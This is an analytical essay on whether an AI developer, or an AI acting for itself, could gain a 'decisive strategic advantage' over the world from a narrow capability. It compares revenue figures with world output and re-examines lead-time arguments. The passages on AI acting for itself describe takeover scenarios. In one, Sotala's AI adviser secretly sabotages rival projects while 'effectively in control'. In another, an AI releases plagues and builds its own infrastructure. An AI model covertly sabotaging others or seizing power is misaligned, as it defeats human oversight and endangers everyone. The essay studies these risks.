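# Could an AI developer gain a decisive strategic advantage from a narrow capability?

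## What is a decisive strategic advantage, and what makes a capability narrow?

A decisive strategic advantage is "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about the possibility of machines that far exceed human intelligence, where he asked whether one AI project might get so far ahead of the others that it could dictate the future. *Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014), part of an online reading group on the book, quotes his definition.

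The idea has since entered policy debate. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", whose adherents expect that the first actor to build superintelligence will gain military and economic dominance over the rest of the world, and so be able to stop every other AI programme. Adherents of a rival "replacement doctrine" expect AI to do much of the work people do now, but without any one actor prevailing over all the others. In these discussions the first actor is usually a state, but some writers think a non-state actor could take over the world in the same way, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026).

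Most versions of the argument assume an AI that is better than people at nearly everything. An AI developer, meaning the organisation that builds and controls a frontier system, might have much less than that. It makes up a small part of the world economy, and its systems might be far better than everyone else's at breaking into computer networks, for example, but give it no particular advantage in steelmaking or logistics. Whether such a developer could still dominate the world depends partly on what domination requires.

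A decisive strategic advantage requires a lead over competitors, which no fixed level of technology guarantees. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology capable of dominating the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) applies the same reasoning to AI. A very advanced system might overwhelm competitors who had only present-day AI, yet give no decisive advantage over competitors whose AI was slightly behind. A forecast that a future system will be enormously powerful is therefore not enough to show that its developer would gain a decisive advantage, because that also depends on what competitors will have by then.

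Domination also has to last. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines a decisive strategic advantage as a position that lets its holder secure its preferred outcomes "across all levers of power" and that the holder can keep indefinitely. A company that could enter any computer network on Earth for a month, until defenders fixed the vulnerabilities, would meet this standard only if it could use that month to gain permanent dominance. The paper calls the technical possibility of a decisive strategic advantage deeply uncertain.

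### Having the advantage and using it

Bostrom's definition concerns what an actor could do. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo stresses this in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), an essay on whether a decisive strategic advantage ("DSA") could arise even if powerful AI arrived over several years. He writes that an actor with a DSA might be too cautious or too ethical to try to take over the world, or might try and fail through bad luck.

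The usual example is the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, an article based on Bostrom's chapter, recounts that Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann both at times favoured a preventive nuclear war against the Soviet Union. The United States instead proposed the Baruch plan in 1946, which would have put nuclear technology under an international agency, but Stalin rejected it. Bostrom explains this kind of restraint by saying that states dislike risking what they have, that conspirators fear being overthrown by their own side, and that a first strike would have done immense human and moral harm. He thinks these considerations would restrain a superintelligent machine less.

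The United States may not have had a decisive advantage to forgo. A commenter on Grace's post objected that the Soviet Union had survived losing a very large part of its territory and most of its manufacturing capacity in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities to atomic bombs would not have crippled it. This claim can't be tested, but it shows how easily people can mistake a spectacular weapon for a decisive one.

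In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale argues that the definition should include willingness, because a pathway that an actor would never use, even in retaliation, can hardly be an advantage for that actor. Pimpale's example is a bioweapon that kills 99 per cent of humanity and spares a chosen few, which a terrorist group might accept but a democracy would not. The argument has some merit, since a company that wants living customers and shareholders cannot dominate the world by a method that kills them. But Bostrom's usage usefully separates whether an actor could dominate from whether it would, because the two questions need different evidence. The first calls for evidence from engineering and economics, and the second for evidence about law, ownership and the character of a firm's leaders.

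A successful takeover would produce a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and exert effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that enforced a few background rules and otherwise went almost unnoticed. A moral code might also qualify if it spread everywhere because its followers favoured one another and punished defectors.

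An actor with a decisive strategic advantage could form a singleton by using its superiority to keep others from catching up. But it might choose not to, and a singleton could also form without any actor having such an advantage, for instance if states gradually agreed to a world government to end arms races.

### Whose advantage is it?

A decisive strategic advantage requires a holder who can direct it toward one end. Grace argues that even if all the copies of one AI program were together far more capable than the rest of humanity, the program might not give anyone such an advantage. Different parties might control different copies and use them for different purposes, in which case the copies would not be a strategic unit. Grace adds that this is the usual outcome when a new technology appears. For example, electric motors do a vast amount of the world's work, but no one controls them all.

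Grace imagines a developer that sells versions of its system to a range of organisations, each adapted to the buyer's goals. In one sense the developer's AI has taken over the world, but the agents are acting on behalf of much of society, so market share is a poor guide to strategic power. A developer whose model did half of the world's office work would collect the fees, and could perhaps threaten to cut customers off, but the work would still serve the customers' purposes. To gain more power than that, the developer would need to keep some hidden control over the copies it had sold, or keep its best systems for its own use. Grace doubts that firms will find it hard to choose between selling and hoarding, because she expects one to be obviously better in the circumstances. For example, she thinks a lone inventor of writing should probably not have kept it secret to try to take power alone.

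Three kinds of holder come up in the literature: a state, a company, and an AI acting for itself.

It is easiest to argue that a state could gain a decisive strategic advantage. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who doubts that small groups can do so, told Kokotajlo that it "wouldn't be crazy" for a major power to pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war handily. A state already has an army and can openly threaten to use it. Pimpale separates "public" capabilities, which work as threats even when everyone knows about them, from "covert" ones, which rivals could neutralise if they found out, and suggests that usually only nation-states can hold the public kind. A secret swarm of armed drones, for example, is valuable to an AI company only as long as the company's government does not know about it.

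A company starts out under a government's jurisdiction. Kokotajlo accepts this, but imagines a corporation gaining control of the United States government without fighting it, through lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery", all enhanced by its technology. "The company" is also hard to define. Grace's summary of Bostrom distinguishes the people who work on a project from the people who control it, and Pimpale asks whether a rogue employee in command of a superintelligence for only a few hours could do what the whole firm could.

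An AI acting for itself would be a third party to all this. Kokotajlo usually imagines that the AIs his corporation built or bought have already taken it over. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) describes a milder version, in which Google follows the recommendations of an AI strategic adviser and grows too powerful for society to stop. Google becomes the dominant world power after code written by the adviser subtly sabotages other AI projects. Google nominally holds the advantage, while the adviser is "confined but effectively in control". AIs acting for themselves would also undermine Grace's reasoning about scattered copies, because copies that shared a goal and could coordinate might form a strategic unit however many customers had paid for them.

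Whether a narrow capability could bring a decisive strategic advantage is mainly a question about the AI developer. States matter as the developer's rivals and as authorities that could seize it. An AI with its own aims matters if the developer might not control its systems.

### Broad and tall advantages

A narrow capability is superiority in one or a few domains, such as weapons, cyberattack or persuasion, but not in production as a whole. The AI system itself may be general, since "narrow" describes only the developer's lead. For example, a developer has a narrow advantage if its model matches competing models at most tasks but is far better at finding software flaws.

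A commenter in the 2021 discussion of Kokotajlo's review distinguished "broad" decisive advantages from "tall" ones. A broad advantage might be a systematic lead across many capabilities, while a tall one would be an overwhelming lead in a single very important capability. The commenter expected tall leads to arise quite naturally, because each capability depends on certain fields of expertise, the easy discoveries in each field come first, and effort spent on one capability is not available for another. Actors that start with different strengths and in different environments would therefore become strong in different capabilities, each making bursts of fast progress when it takes up something new.

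Kokotajlo agreed with part of this picture but raised a difficulty. If taking over the world requires many capabilities at once, the uneven jumps may average out. One faction might leap ahead in robotics and another in code-breaking, leaving the factions about equally able to take over the world. He did not claim to know whether this would happen. A tall advantage is decisive only if a single capability, or a very short list of them, is enough.

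Sotala has made the most direct case that a few capabilities could be enough for a decisive strategic advantage. He argues that superintelligence interests people because it would include whatever abilities a world takeover requires, and that an AI with only those abilities would be just as dangerous, even if it were mediocre at everything else. He calls these abilities "crucial capabilities", and his candidates are social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. How good the AI has to be at them depends on the defences it faces. For example, the same skill at making pathogens could be a major or a minor threat, depending on how well the world can defend against disease.

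Sotala's earlier essay, *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, describes an AI that becomes better at biological attack than humanity is at biological defence, and that acquires moderate skill in logistics and production. It releases plagues that decimate human society, then uses drone factories it has legally bought to build its own infrastructure and occupy abandoned facilities. Sotala writes that if attack is easier than defence, a relatively small advantage in the right skill might be enough. He cites the security expert Bruce Schneier, who observes that a defender has to succeed every time and an attacker only once. Schneier also observes that society has mostly won so far, because attackers cannot do enough damage to bring down the underlying social system.

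Even in this scenario, the tall advantage needs other abilities to support it. Sotala argues that a destructive plan requires the capacity to rebuild afterwards, since an AI that depends on electricity from human-run power plants gains nothing by killing the people who run them. The commenter who proposed the broad and tall distinction added that ideas in software turn into working capability unusually easily, but must produce something other than software before they amount to a strategic threat. The supporting abilities only need to be adequate, and a rich company could buy some of them, as Sotala's AI buys its factories, though it could not so easily buy the obedience of the people it meant to rule, or manage without them.

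### Powers short of domination

An actor could do great harm or gain great influence without meeting Bostrom's threshold. Sotala defines a "major strategic advantage" as one sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, where a catastrophe means serious damage to human well-being on a global scale and ten million or more deaths. He introduced the term because an AI might have reason to act before it was sure of success. If several AIs each had a chance of taking over the world and one of them waited, another might act first. A premature attempt could kill hundreds of millions of people without putting anyone in charge.

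By this measure, several governments hold a major strategic advantage today. As Sotala notes, whoever has authority over a nuclear power's arsenal could start a third world war without superhuman intelligence. That does not put each of these governments in a position to rule the world. Similarly, a developer whose system could design a pandemic or shut down power grids across a continent would gain terrible destructive power but would still be far from able to govern.

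Another lesser kind of power is the ability to block others from doing certain things without being able to run the world. Pimpale treats a strong form of this power as the real test of a decisive advantage. An actor passes if it has the ability and plausible political will to stop all other actors from developing technology stronger than its own, while it continues to develop its own. Pimpale argues that such an actor will eventually dominate the world, because it can keep advancing while holding everyone else back. The test is demanding. Sabotaging one competitor's training run would delay only that competitor, but the test covers every laboratory in every country, including any that the developer has not discovered.

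The commenter diegocaleiro, replying to Grace's post, proposed a weaker form of singleton that might only hold back the evolutionary pressures that would otherwise reward maximal efficiency over everything else people value. Christiano replied that a singleton with such limited capacity would not be very important, and that he was not sure what it would mean.

### Three routes for a developer

Christiano, in a guest contribution to Grace's post, argued that larger groups overtake a small developer unless its technological edge outweighs its small size, which would take an enormous jump in productivity. On this view, a developer can dominate only by becoming large or productive enough to outcompete everyone else combined. A participant in the discussion of Kokotajlo's review suggested that controlling resources equal to more than half of the world's GDP would probably permit conquest by military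 force, and treated that figure as an upper bound on what a conqueror would need. A head start might lower that bound.

Diegocaleiro thought Christiano's requirement was too strong and proposed two ways around it. First, he argued that controlling one well-chosen part of the economy might be enough, and gave the armed forces of every northern-hemisphere country as an example. A developer that could defeat or disable those forces would not also need to match the world's farms and factories. Second, a developer that took wealth from others faster, in absolute terms, than the world economy grew could eventually own most of what the world produced without having produced it.

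## How large a share of world output would a developer need?

Christiano's case against a small developer gaining a decisive advantage is based on how new technology usually spreads. In his 2014 contribution to Grace's post, he argued that a small group with a better technology still does further research more slowly than the rest of the world, because the rest of the world is so much bigger. The group will usually sell or lease its technology before anyone overtakes it, since a technology is useful in proportion to the scale on which people deploy it. In wartime the group has somewhat less reason to sell, because the buyer might be an enemy, but Christiano expected that allies would still share technology with one another until at most a handful of factions were left.

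Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need "something like a 10,000-fold increase in productivity" to outcompete the rest of the world. He called such a jump conceivable but unlikely.

### Christiano's arithmetic

Suppose that a developer produces *b* dollars' worth of output a year and everyone else produces *R*. If the developer becomes *m* times as productive and nobody else changes, it will produce *mb*, and its share of world output will be

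*mb* / (*mb* + *R*)

The developer reaches half of world output when *mb* equals *R*, so it needs a multiplier of *R*/*b*. World output was roughly $80 trillion in 2014. If a team with a budget of $1 billion produced about $1 billion of output, it would have to become 80,000 times as productive to match everyone else combined. A 10,000-fold increase would bring its output to $10 trillion, about 11 per cent of the new world total of $90 trillion.

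In his reply to diegocaleiro's point about armies, Christiano wrote that even a 10,000-fold increase would leave the team with "a modest fraction of total output", so he was not claiming that his figure would give it half of the world economy. He added that with a 1,000-fold increase, the team would still be smaller than the world's militaries. With that increase, the team would produce $1 trillion a year, while governments spent about $1.8 trillion on their armed forces in 2014.

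He did not explain how he arrived at 10,000, but the number makes sense if the contest is over research. The world spends roughly 2 per cent of its output on research and development, or about $1.6 trillion in 2014. A billion-dollar team that did only research would match that effort if its productivity rose 1,600-fold. With a 10,000-fold increase, it would do about six times as much research as everyone else. It would then pull further ahead in technology each year while producing only a ninth of the world's goods and services.

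In some ways, the formula makes the developer's task look easier than it would be. It assumes that nobody else benefits from the new technology. If everyone else becomes *k* times as productive, the developer needs a multiplier of *kR*/*b*, so if the technology spread and doubled the rest of the world's productivity, the requirement would rise from 80,000 to 160,000. The formula also ignores prices and physical limits. A team that becomes 10,000 times better at designing chips does not automatically have 10,000 times as many chips, and if it did, it could not sell them all at the old price.

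In another way, the formula overstates the productivity increase a developer needs, because it treats the developer's budget as fixed. A developer with a promising product can attract customers and investors, and if its budget grows a hundredfold, it needs only a hundredth of that increase. AI developers have grown enormously since 2014.

### The same sum in late 2026

OpenAI's annualised revenue (its recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was almost $50 billion in September 2026, according to a person who spoke to Reuters (KSL, *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*). Earlier reports had put it much higher (Mills 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). OpenAI expects to reach $70 billion by the end of the year, according to Bloomberg (Dina 2026, *OpenAI revenue gap came from 'OpenAI's own investors'*).

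Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to The News International's *OpenAI's revenue run rate nears $70 billion* (2026). That article repeated the mistaken figure for OpenAI, so its number for Anthropic may also be wrong.

Google is harder to compare with other developers because its AI work is part of a much larger business. Its parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of roughly $400 billion in 2025, mostly from advertising.

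The table compares these amounts with world output, which is around $120 trillion in 2026.

| Developer and measure | Amount | Share of world output | Multiplier needed for half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's team, budget (2014) | $1 billion | 0.001% | 80,000 |
| OpenAI, annualised revenue (September 2026) | $50 billion | 0.04% | 2,400 |
| Anthropic, annualised revenue (July 2026) | $65 billion | 0.05% | 1,850 |
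| OpenAI, expected run rate (end of 2026) | $70 billion | 0.06% | 1,700 |
| Alphabet, revenue of the whole company (2025) | $400 billion | 0.33% | 300 |

Relative to the world economy, Anthropic is about 40 times as large as the team Christiano imagined, but it still accounts for less than a thousandth of world output. To reach half, it would need a larger increase in productivity than any large company has ever achieved.

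The smaller targets look much closer than they did in 2014. A 1,000-fold increase would now take Anthropic's output to $65 trillion, about 35 per cent of the new world total. The company would need to become about 45 times as productive to match the world's annual military spending of nearly $3 trillion, and about 37 times as productive to match the world's spending on research and development, if it put all its revenue into research. Matching military budgets for a year would not give a company the same strength as the world's armies, which have built up weapons, training and legal authority over decades. The comparison works better for research, because AI can do much of it directly.

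### Revenue, value added, spending and market value

These shares depend on how one measures a company's output, and revenue overstates it. When Anthropic pays a cloud company for computing power and the cloud company pays a utility for electricity, some of the same money appears in the revenue of all three. World output includes that money only once. Economists avoid double counting by using value added, which is a company's sales minus what it buys from other companies. What remains covers pay, profit and wear on the company's equipment.

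By this measure, even a well-known AI company can be tiny. Anthropic's revenue grew 12-fold in 2025, but it lost more than $8 billion on its operations (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*). Its value added was positive only if its payroll and depreciation together exceeded that loss. National accounts treat a company's in-house research as investment, which raises its value added somewhat. Anthropic's finances have also improved since then. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, an analysis of the company's prospectus, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) puts its cash flow in the first half of 2026 at positive $3.9 billion.

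Measuring a developer's share by its spending gives a larger number, because a company can spend investors' money as well as what it earns. Christiano's example also used a budget. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion on hand. If it spent all of that plus a year's revenue at July's rate in one year, it would spend $196 billion, or 0.16 per cent of world output. The multiplier needed for half would then fall to about 610. Anthropic could do this only once without raising more money.

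Anthropic has also promised to spend much more than it has. Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, reported $518 billion of computing commitments that the company largely cannot cancel. A month later Mowshowitz counted roughly $800 billion, while Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, attached a "$441 billion asterisk" to the company. These totals probably cover different sets of contracts. Even if all $800 billion fell due in one year, it would be less than 0.7 per cent of world output.

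A company's market value is what investors would pay today for a claim on all its future profits, so it should be compared with the world's total wealth. Comparing it with a year's world output is like comparing the price of a house with a year's rent. Market value can also change greatly while the company goes on producing much the same things.

Coverage of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before it sold shares to the public, shows the confusion this can cause. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reported a net loss of $80.7 billion. Mowshowitz explains that the loss arose because the company's shares had become more valuable. Investors held notes whose value rose with the share price, and Anthropic had to record the increase as a cost. According to Dina, $34 billion of its $42 billion loss for 2025 was also an accounting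 charge.

Spending is probably the most useful of the four for a question about domination, because it measures the resources a company can direct in a given year. But even spending overstates what a developer could use for its own purposes, since much of the money pays for computers that serve customers. The developer could redirect those computers only by giving up the revenue that pays for them.

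A developer's share of the world's AI computing power ("compute") would be far higher than any share in the table, because a few companies hold most of it. But compute is only a small part of the economy, so a company could own a quarter of the world's AI chips and still command less than 1 per cent of the world's resources. Its share of compute would be the better guide to its power only if compute could replace most other resources.

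### Is half of world output the right threshold?

Half of world output is a natural threshold because an actor with that much might be able to rely on military force alone. A participant in the discussion of *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* proposed it as an upper bound, wanting a figure that would hold even if AI turned out to be poor at persuasion and nobody found a hidden weakness in human civilisation. The participant expected the point of no return to come well before then, and suggested also looking for a lower bound, possibly based on the most persuasive people in history, none of whom took over the world by persuasion. An estimate of what a developer would need could then lie between the two.

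An actor with half of world output would not be sure to win, because everyone else could unite against it with equal resources. The United States came out of the Second World War with between a third and a half of world output, by common estimates, and the only atomic bombs, yet people still disagree about whether it could have dominated the world. The rest of the world seldom unites, though, and an actor with half of world output would be several times larger than any single opponent. But it would still need time to turn factories and offices into an army, and nuclear weapons allow a poor country to deter a much richer one.

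A company has a further difficulty, because the participant's argument was about *controlling* resources, and most of what a developer produces serves its customers. The developer would also have to keep paying its suppliers and obeying its government. Half of world output is therefore a plausible upper bound for a state that can tax and conscript, and a much less certain one for a company. (Half also matters in the researcher Tom Davidson's work on whether one actor could outgrow the rest of the world, but there it is a condition for growth and involves no fighting.)

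A more basic objection is that income may be a poor measure of power. Kokotajlo took this view in 2019, when he first argued that a decisive strategic advantage could arise gradually. He pointed out that Hernán Cortés had less than a hundred-thousandth of the region's income when he landed in Mexico. His critic agreed that income and power are different, but answered that they are closer in the modern world because so much is for sale. The critic also doubted that AI companies have a larger share of the world's military power than of its spending. That doubt seems right. OpenAI's revenue is about 0.04 per cent of world output and it has no army, so its income currently overstates its power.

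Income could also understate a developer's power. In the comments on Grace's post, diegocaleiro observed that the economy includes only what people trade. If he became 10,000 times better at building houses and built one for himself, the local economy would grow only if he started selling houses. He compared a superintelligence to a large island with much internal trade that outsiders can't see. Similarly, if a developer used its best system only for its own research, its revenue might stay flat, or fall as it diverted computers from customers, while its capabilities were growing fastest. Anyone watching for a dangerous concentration of power would need to know what the developer did with its computers as well as what it earned.

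In a later debate about Christiano's views, one critic wondered whether it made sense to judge AI by its share of the economy at all. The critic said that if the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, had some chance of creating a black hole, nobody would dismiss the danger because the collider cost such a small fraction of world GDP. Christiano answered that he was predicting fairly continuous progress in AI, and that this did not make AI safe.

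The collider example fits destruction better than domination. An actor that wants to rule has to watch, supply and discipline billions of people for years, and it needs the resources to pay for this even if it won power with a single weapon. AI might make ruling much cheaper by doing the work of police and administrators. That would reduce the share of world output the developer needs, but it would still need enough computers, machines and electricity to do that work.

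Kokotajlo suggested replacing GDP with several measures, one for each skill or combination of skills that might bring a point of no return. He also guessed that a corporation with 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a transition lasting several years could probably gain a decisive strategic advantage. This threshold is below half, and strategically relevant research is a much smaller total than world output, so a leading developer might come near the threshold while its share of world output was still far below 1 per cent. The guess depends on how much a lead in research helps.

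### How would a tiny developer become a large one?

The critic who answered Kokotajlo in 2019 also objected that his argument began too late. Kokotajlo had reasoned from the great powers of the industrial age, and suggested that a 30-year technological lead would have let one of them take over the world. But those countries' output was already not far from the world's. A project with a billion dollars a year was about a hundred-thousandth the size of the world economy, and would have to double about seventeen times to match it. The critic's point was that an argument starting with a project only three doublings short of taking over the world leaves out the earlier growth, which most needs explaining.

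The critic's extreme example was that everyone on Earth except one person could easily take over the world from that person, but this would surprise nobody and teach us nothing. The worry about AI is that something very small might take over the world.

Kokotajlo replied that he had partly been thinking of a large country that grew quickly with the help of AI, and that it would still be very serious if such a country took over the world. It would be, but we could not infer much from it about a developer. Grace had made a similar point about the Manhattan Project, writing that even if the United States could have dominated the world with its first atomic bombs, any small group within the project would have found it hard to do so.

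Christiano's imagined team was about sixteen doublings from half of world output. On 2026 figures, Anthropic and OpenAI are about eleven doublings away, after allowing for the growth of the world economy. Anthropic grew 12-fold in 2025, which is more than three and a half doublings. If it kept up that pace and the rest of the world economy did not grow, it would reach half of world output in about three years.

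The trend is unlikely to continue so simply. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, though he thinks it probably picked up again in the fourth. Customers were also easiest to find for the early doublings. A company can grow from $5 billion to $60 billion by taking over part of what businesses already spend on software and staff. To grow from $60 billion to $60 trillion, it would have to replace or create a large part of the world economy, including the parts that mine, build and transport things.

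These companies' growth also fits Christiano's account better than the idea of a lone project getting far ahead of everyone else. They sold access to their systems as widely as they could. OpenAI and Anthropic became large at the same time, so each is now part of the "rest of the world" that the other would have to outcompete. If a new technique made both of them a hundred times as productive, neither would gain an advantage over the other.

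Future doublings might instead come from AI systems that improve their successors. Mowshowitz describes "closing the loop" in this way as Anthropic's core business plan. On his reading of the prospectus, the company believes it will lose to its rivals if it fails. It evidently expects them to be trying the same thing. Such research could raise productivity much faster than new customers and investors could raise revenue, and it is the most likely source of anything like the multipliers in the table. A developer that succeeded alone would be in a much stronger position than one that succeeded a few weeks before its competitors.

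### An abrupt change in what resources are worth

Christiano allowed for one way a small company might suddenly gain a large share of the world's resources, through an abrupt change in the relative importance of different resources. He gave the example of AI research capacity, which could go from a small part of the world's resources to most of them. A company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources "could find itself with 90%" because it already held the things that had become valuable.

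This scenario is demanding because a company's share of the world's resources can be no larger than its share of the newly valuable resource, unless it also owns a good deal of everything else. To end up with 90 per cent of the total, it would have to own at least 90 per cent of that resource, and the resource would have to account for at least 90 per cent of all value. A company with a quarter of the world's AI compute could never get much beyond a quarter of the world's resources this way, however valuable compute became. If a company owned all of the scarce resource and nothing else, the resource would have to become about 90,000 times as valuable relative to everything else to raise the company's share from 0.01 to 90 per cent. That is about the same as the productivity increase that a billion-dollar team needed in 2014.

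The change would also have to be quick and surprising. Christiano wrote that a slow change would not matter much, presumably because others would have time to buy or build the resource themselves. He thought the scenario was not too likely overall, and that clearer communication and better decisions could make it much less likely. In his exchange with Kokotajlo, he applied the same reasoning to compute, arguing that a project with more compute than everyone else combined would already have to account for a large fraction of the world's spending, unless the market had severely mispriced compute.

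As in Christiano's scenario, the rise in the value of AI compute since 2023 surprised many people and has made a small group of companies far more important. But it has happened publicly and over several years. Investors, governments and rival companies have responded by paying for more chips and data centres, as Christiano expected people to do when a change is slow enough to notice.

Developers have also had to pay for most of what they gained. In a true revaluation, a company becomes rich because what it already owns rises in value. Anthropic instead obtained its compute by promising suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars, at prices that already reflected AI developers' demand. Much of the benefit therefore went to the companies that make chips and own data centres. Google is better placed than Anthropic or OpenAI because it designs its own AI chips and owns many of the data centres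 they run in.

Long contracts might still produce something like Christiano's jump on a smaller scale. If Anthropic has fixed the price of its future compute and compute then becomes ten times as valuable, its contracts will be worth trillions of dollars. If demand collapses instead, it will owe huge sums for computers it doesn't need. But a supplier losing trillions on such a contract would have a strong reason to break it, and a government might take the computers for itself.

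The asset that best fits Christiano's description may be an unreleased model and the knowledge of how to build it, which a developer does not have to rent. These make up a negligible part of the world's measured wealth, and one company can own them completely. Their value could rise very quickly if the model proved able to do most of the world's research, but the company would keep that value only until someone else built or stole a model nearly as good.

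## Can being first make up for being small?

In 2019 Kokotajlo argued that a lead of a few years over competitors, or perhaps only a few months, might be long enough to take over the world.

Kokotajlo was answering people who thought that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage only through a sudden leap in capability. They expected continuous progress, with many projects sharing the gains through trade and theft, and they often cited Christiano's description of the future as "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster". Kokotajlo accepted that description for the sake of argument, but still thought there was at least a 30 per cent chance that a single project or AI would at some point be able to take over.

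### Thirty years' progress in three

The argument starts with Kokotajlo's claim that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have beaten the entire world of 30 years earlier. He guessed that the Germany of 1939 stood about 400 points above the whole world of 1910 in Elo ratings, the chess system in which a player with that lead wins about 90 per cent of the time. His best evidence came from weapons. Iron-hulled steamships made the leading fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and were themselves obsolete a decade or so later. A fighter plane could have shot down planes 30 years older until it ran out of ammunition.

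No industrial power ever had a 30-year lead over its contemporaries, because several advanced together and kept one another in check. Kokotajlo inferred that a power with such a lead could have conquered the rest. If progress becomes ten times as fast, three years will bring as much change as 30 did before, so a three-year lead should be enough. If it becomes 100 times as fast, a lead of 3.6 months should be enough. He thought leads of this length were fairly common in technology.

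He imagined the leading AI companies "going quiet" after huge investments or nationalisation, with the best of them starting a year ahead. Leaks, spying and sales cut its lead to six months, but he wrote that six months of progress by then equals 15 to 150 years at the old pace. At the speeds he gave, 10 to 100 times the old pace, six months equals only 5 to 50 years. It reaches 30 years only if progress is at least 60 times as fast.

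### Germany in 1910 and America in Afghanistan

The claim about 30-year leads is less secure than the history of warships suggests. One commenter objected that if the Germany of 1939 had been moved to 1910, it would have lost most of its fighting power because the trade it relied on would not have existed. The commenter argued that Germany had too little fuel and ammunition in reserve to finish conquering Europe, and that the industry of 1910 could not have supplied enough fuel and steel to keep its tanks moving. Kokotajlo replied that Germany would have taken western Europe before its economy collapsed, or would have rebuilt its economy in a year or two and conquered the world then. He later called himself "just an armchair general" and conceded that the commenter might be right.

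The same commenter offered Afghanistan as a real example of roughly the technological gap Kokotajlo had in mind. When the United States invaded in 2001, most of the serious weapons in the country dated from the Soviet war that ended in 1989. The Americans overthrew the government within months but failed politically, and the Taliban returned to power in 2021. Kokotajlo agreed about the outcome but was unsure what it implied for AI. At the least, the case suggests that a technological lead helps much more with defeating an army than with governing the population afterward.

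The German example is also hard to apply to a company. Another commenter pointed out that an aircraft manufacturer sent back 30 years might be unable to build much, because it would need materials and parts that other companies had not yet invented. Similarly, an AI developer with software far ahead of its time might still have to run it on the same chips as everyone else. The commenter thought the argument still held, because software seemed to be advancing faster than hardware.

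The lead an actor needs also depends on its size. Kokotajlo thought that the Estonia of 2020 could probably have taken over the world of 1920, but he was less sure about the world of 1970. If a country of 1.3 million people might need a lead of more than 50 years, then the 30-year figure applies to great powers, and a company with a few thousand staff would presumably need an even longer lead than Estonia.

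### Hoarding discoveries or selling them

Kokotajlo used a simple model to explain how a small project could stay ahead of a much larger world. Each project discovers ideas at its own rate and decides whether to publish them or keep them secret. It can use all the public ideas plus its own secret ones. Suppose there are 900 public ideas, the leader has 100 secret ones, and its nearest competitor has 80. The leader can use 1,000 ideas and the competitor 980, although the rest of the world has discovered far more than either. If having more ideas makes research faster, the gap will grow. The leader can therefore stay ahead without discovering more than everyone else combined, contrary to the view Kokotajlo was answering.

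Secrets do get out, but Kokotajlo expected espionage to speed up much less than research, partly because a human spy still has to rise through the organisation. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb. Britain failed to keep its early industrial technology from leaving the country, but it had to guard a whole economy for decades, while an AI company would have to guard one organisation for a few years or months. A commenter said that even a competitor who stole the leader's source code might need more than 0.3 years to learn to use it as well as the people who wrote it.

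Christiano objected that a project that hoarded its technology would run short of money. Companies already use one another's secret innovations, he argued, because they buy the products that contain them. A project that refuses to sell anything has less to spend on computers, energy and other people's technology, so it falls behind the projects that trade. Kokotajlo answered that DeepMind was then losing roughly a billion dollars a year and its parent company kept funding it. But he came to see that relying on a backer might not work if AI was making the economy grow very quickly. A backer that could afford the leading project one year might, three years later, be poor compared with the backers of projects that had sold their technology.

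Wei Dai, another participant, suggested getting around the problem by selling the use of an innovation without revealing how it works. Google does this with its search engine. Frontier developers now do much the same, since their customers send requests to a model over the internet and never receive the model itself. A developer can therefore earn income and keep its secrets, although competitors can learn something by training their own models on the model's answers.

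Christiano also replied that a project productive enough to win by hoarding could have won by selling products. Kokotajlo doubted this because he expected that a company that reached such a position through sales would be taxed, nationalised or copied.

### The mistake in the argument

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo withdrew his main argument because he had confused two ways of measuring a lead. Commenters had criticized his claim that a project could keep its lead for several years, but by his account none of them had found this mistake.

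A lead in ideas is the number of discoveries that the leader has and the follower lacks. A clock-time lead is how long the follower would need to reach the point where the leader stands now. They are related by a simple formula:

*clock-time lead* = *lead in ideas* / *ideas the follower gains per year*

A lead of 100 ideas amounts to ten years if the follower gains 10 ideas a year, but only one year if the follower gains 100.

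If every project keeps all its discoveries secret, the leader gets further ahead in ideas, but its lead in time stays the same. Kokotajlo compares the leader and the follower to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows as they speed up, but the second car still passes every point three seconds after the first.

In practice, projects get many of their ideas from public research. Kokotajlo supposes that the leader makes 10 per cent of its new discoveries itself and that the other 90 per cent are available to everyone. This is like a strong wind that pushes both cars equally and provides 90 per cent of the leading car's acceleration. The distance between the cars still grows slightly, but the time between them shrinks greatly.

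Suppose each project gains about 10 ideas a year and the leader is 30 ideas ahead, a three-year lead. Progress then becomes ten times as fast. Over the next year, both projects gain 90 ideas from public research, while the leader finds 10 more of its own and the follower finds 8. The leader is now 32 ideas ahead, but the follower is gaining 98 ideas a year, so it needs only four months to reach the leader's present position.

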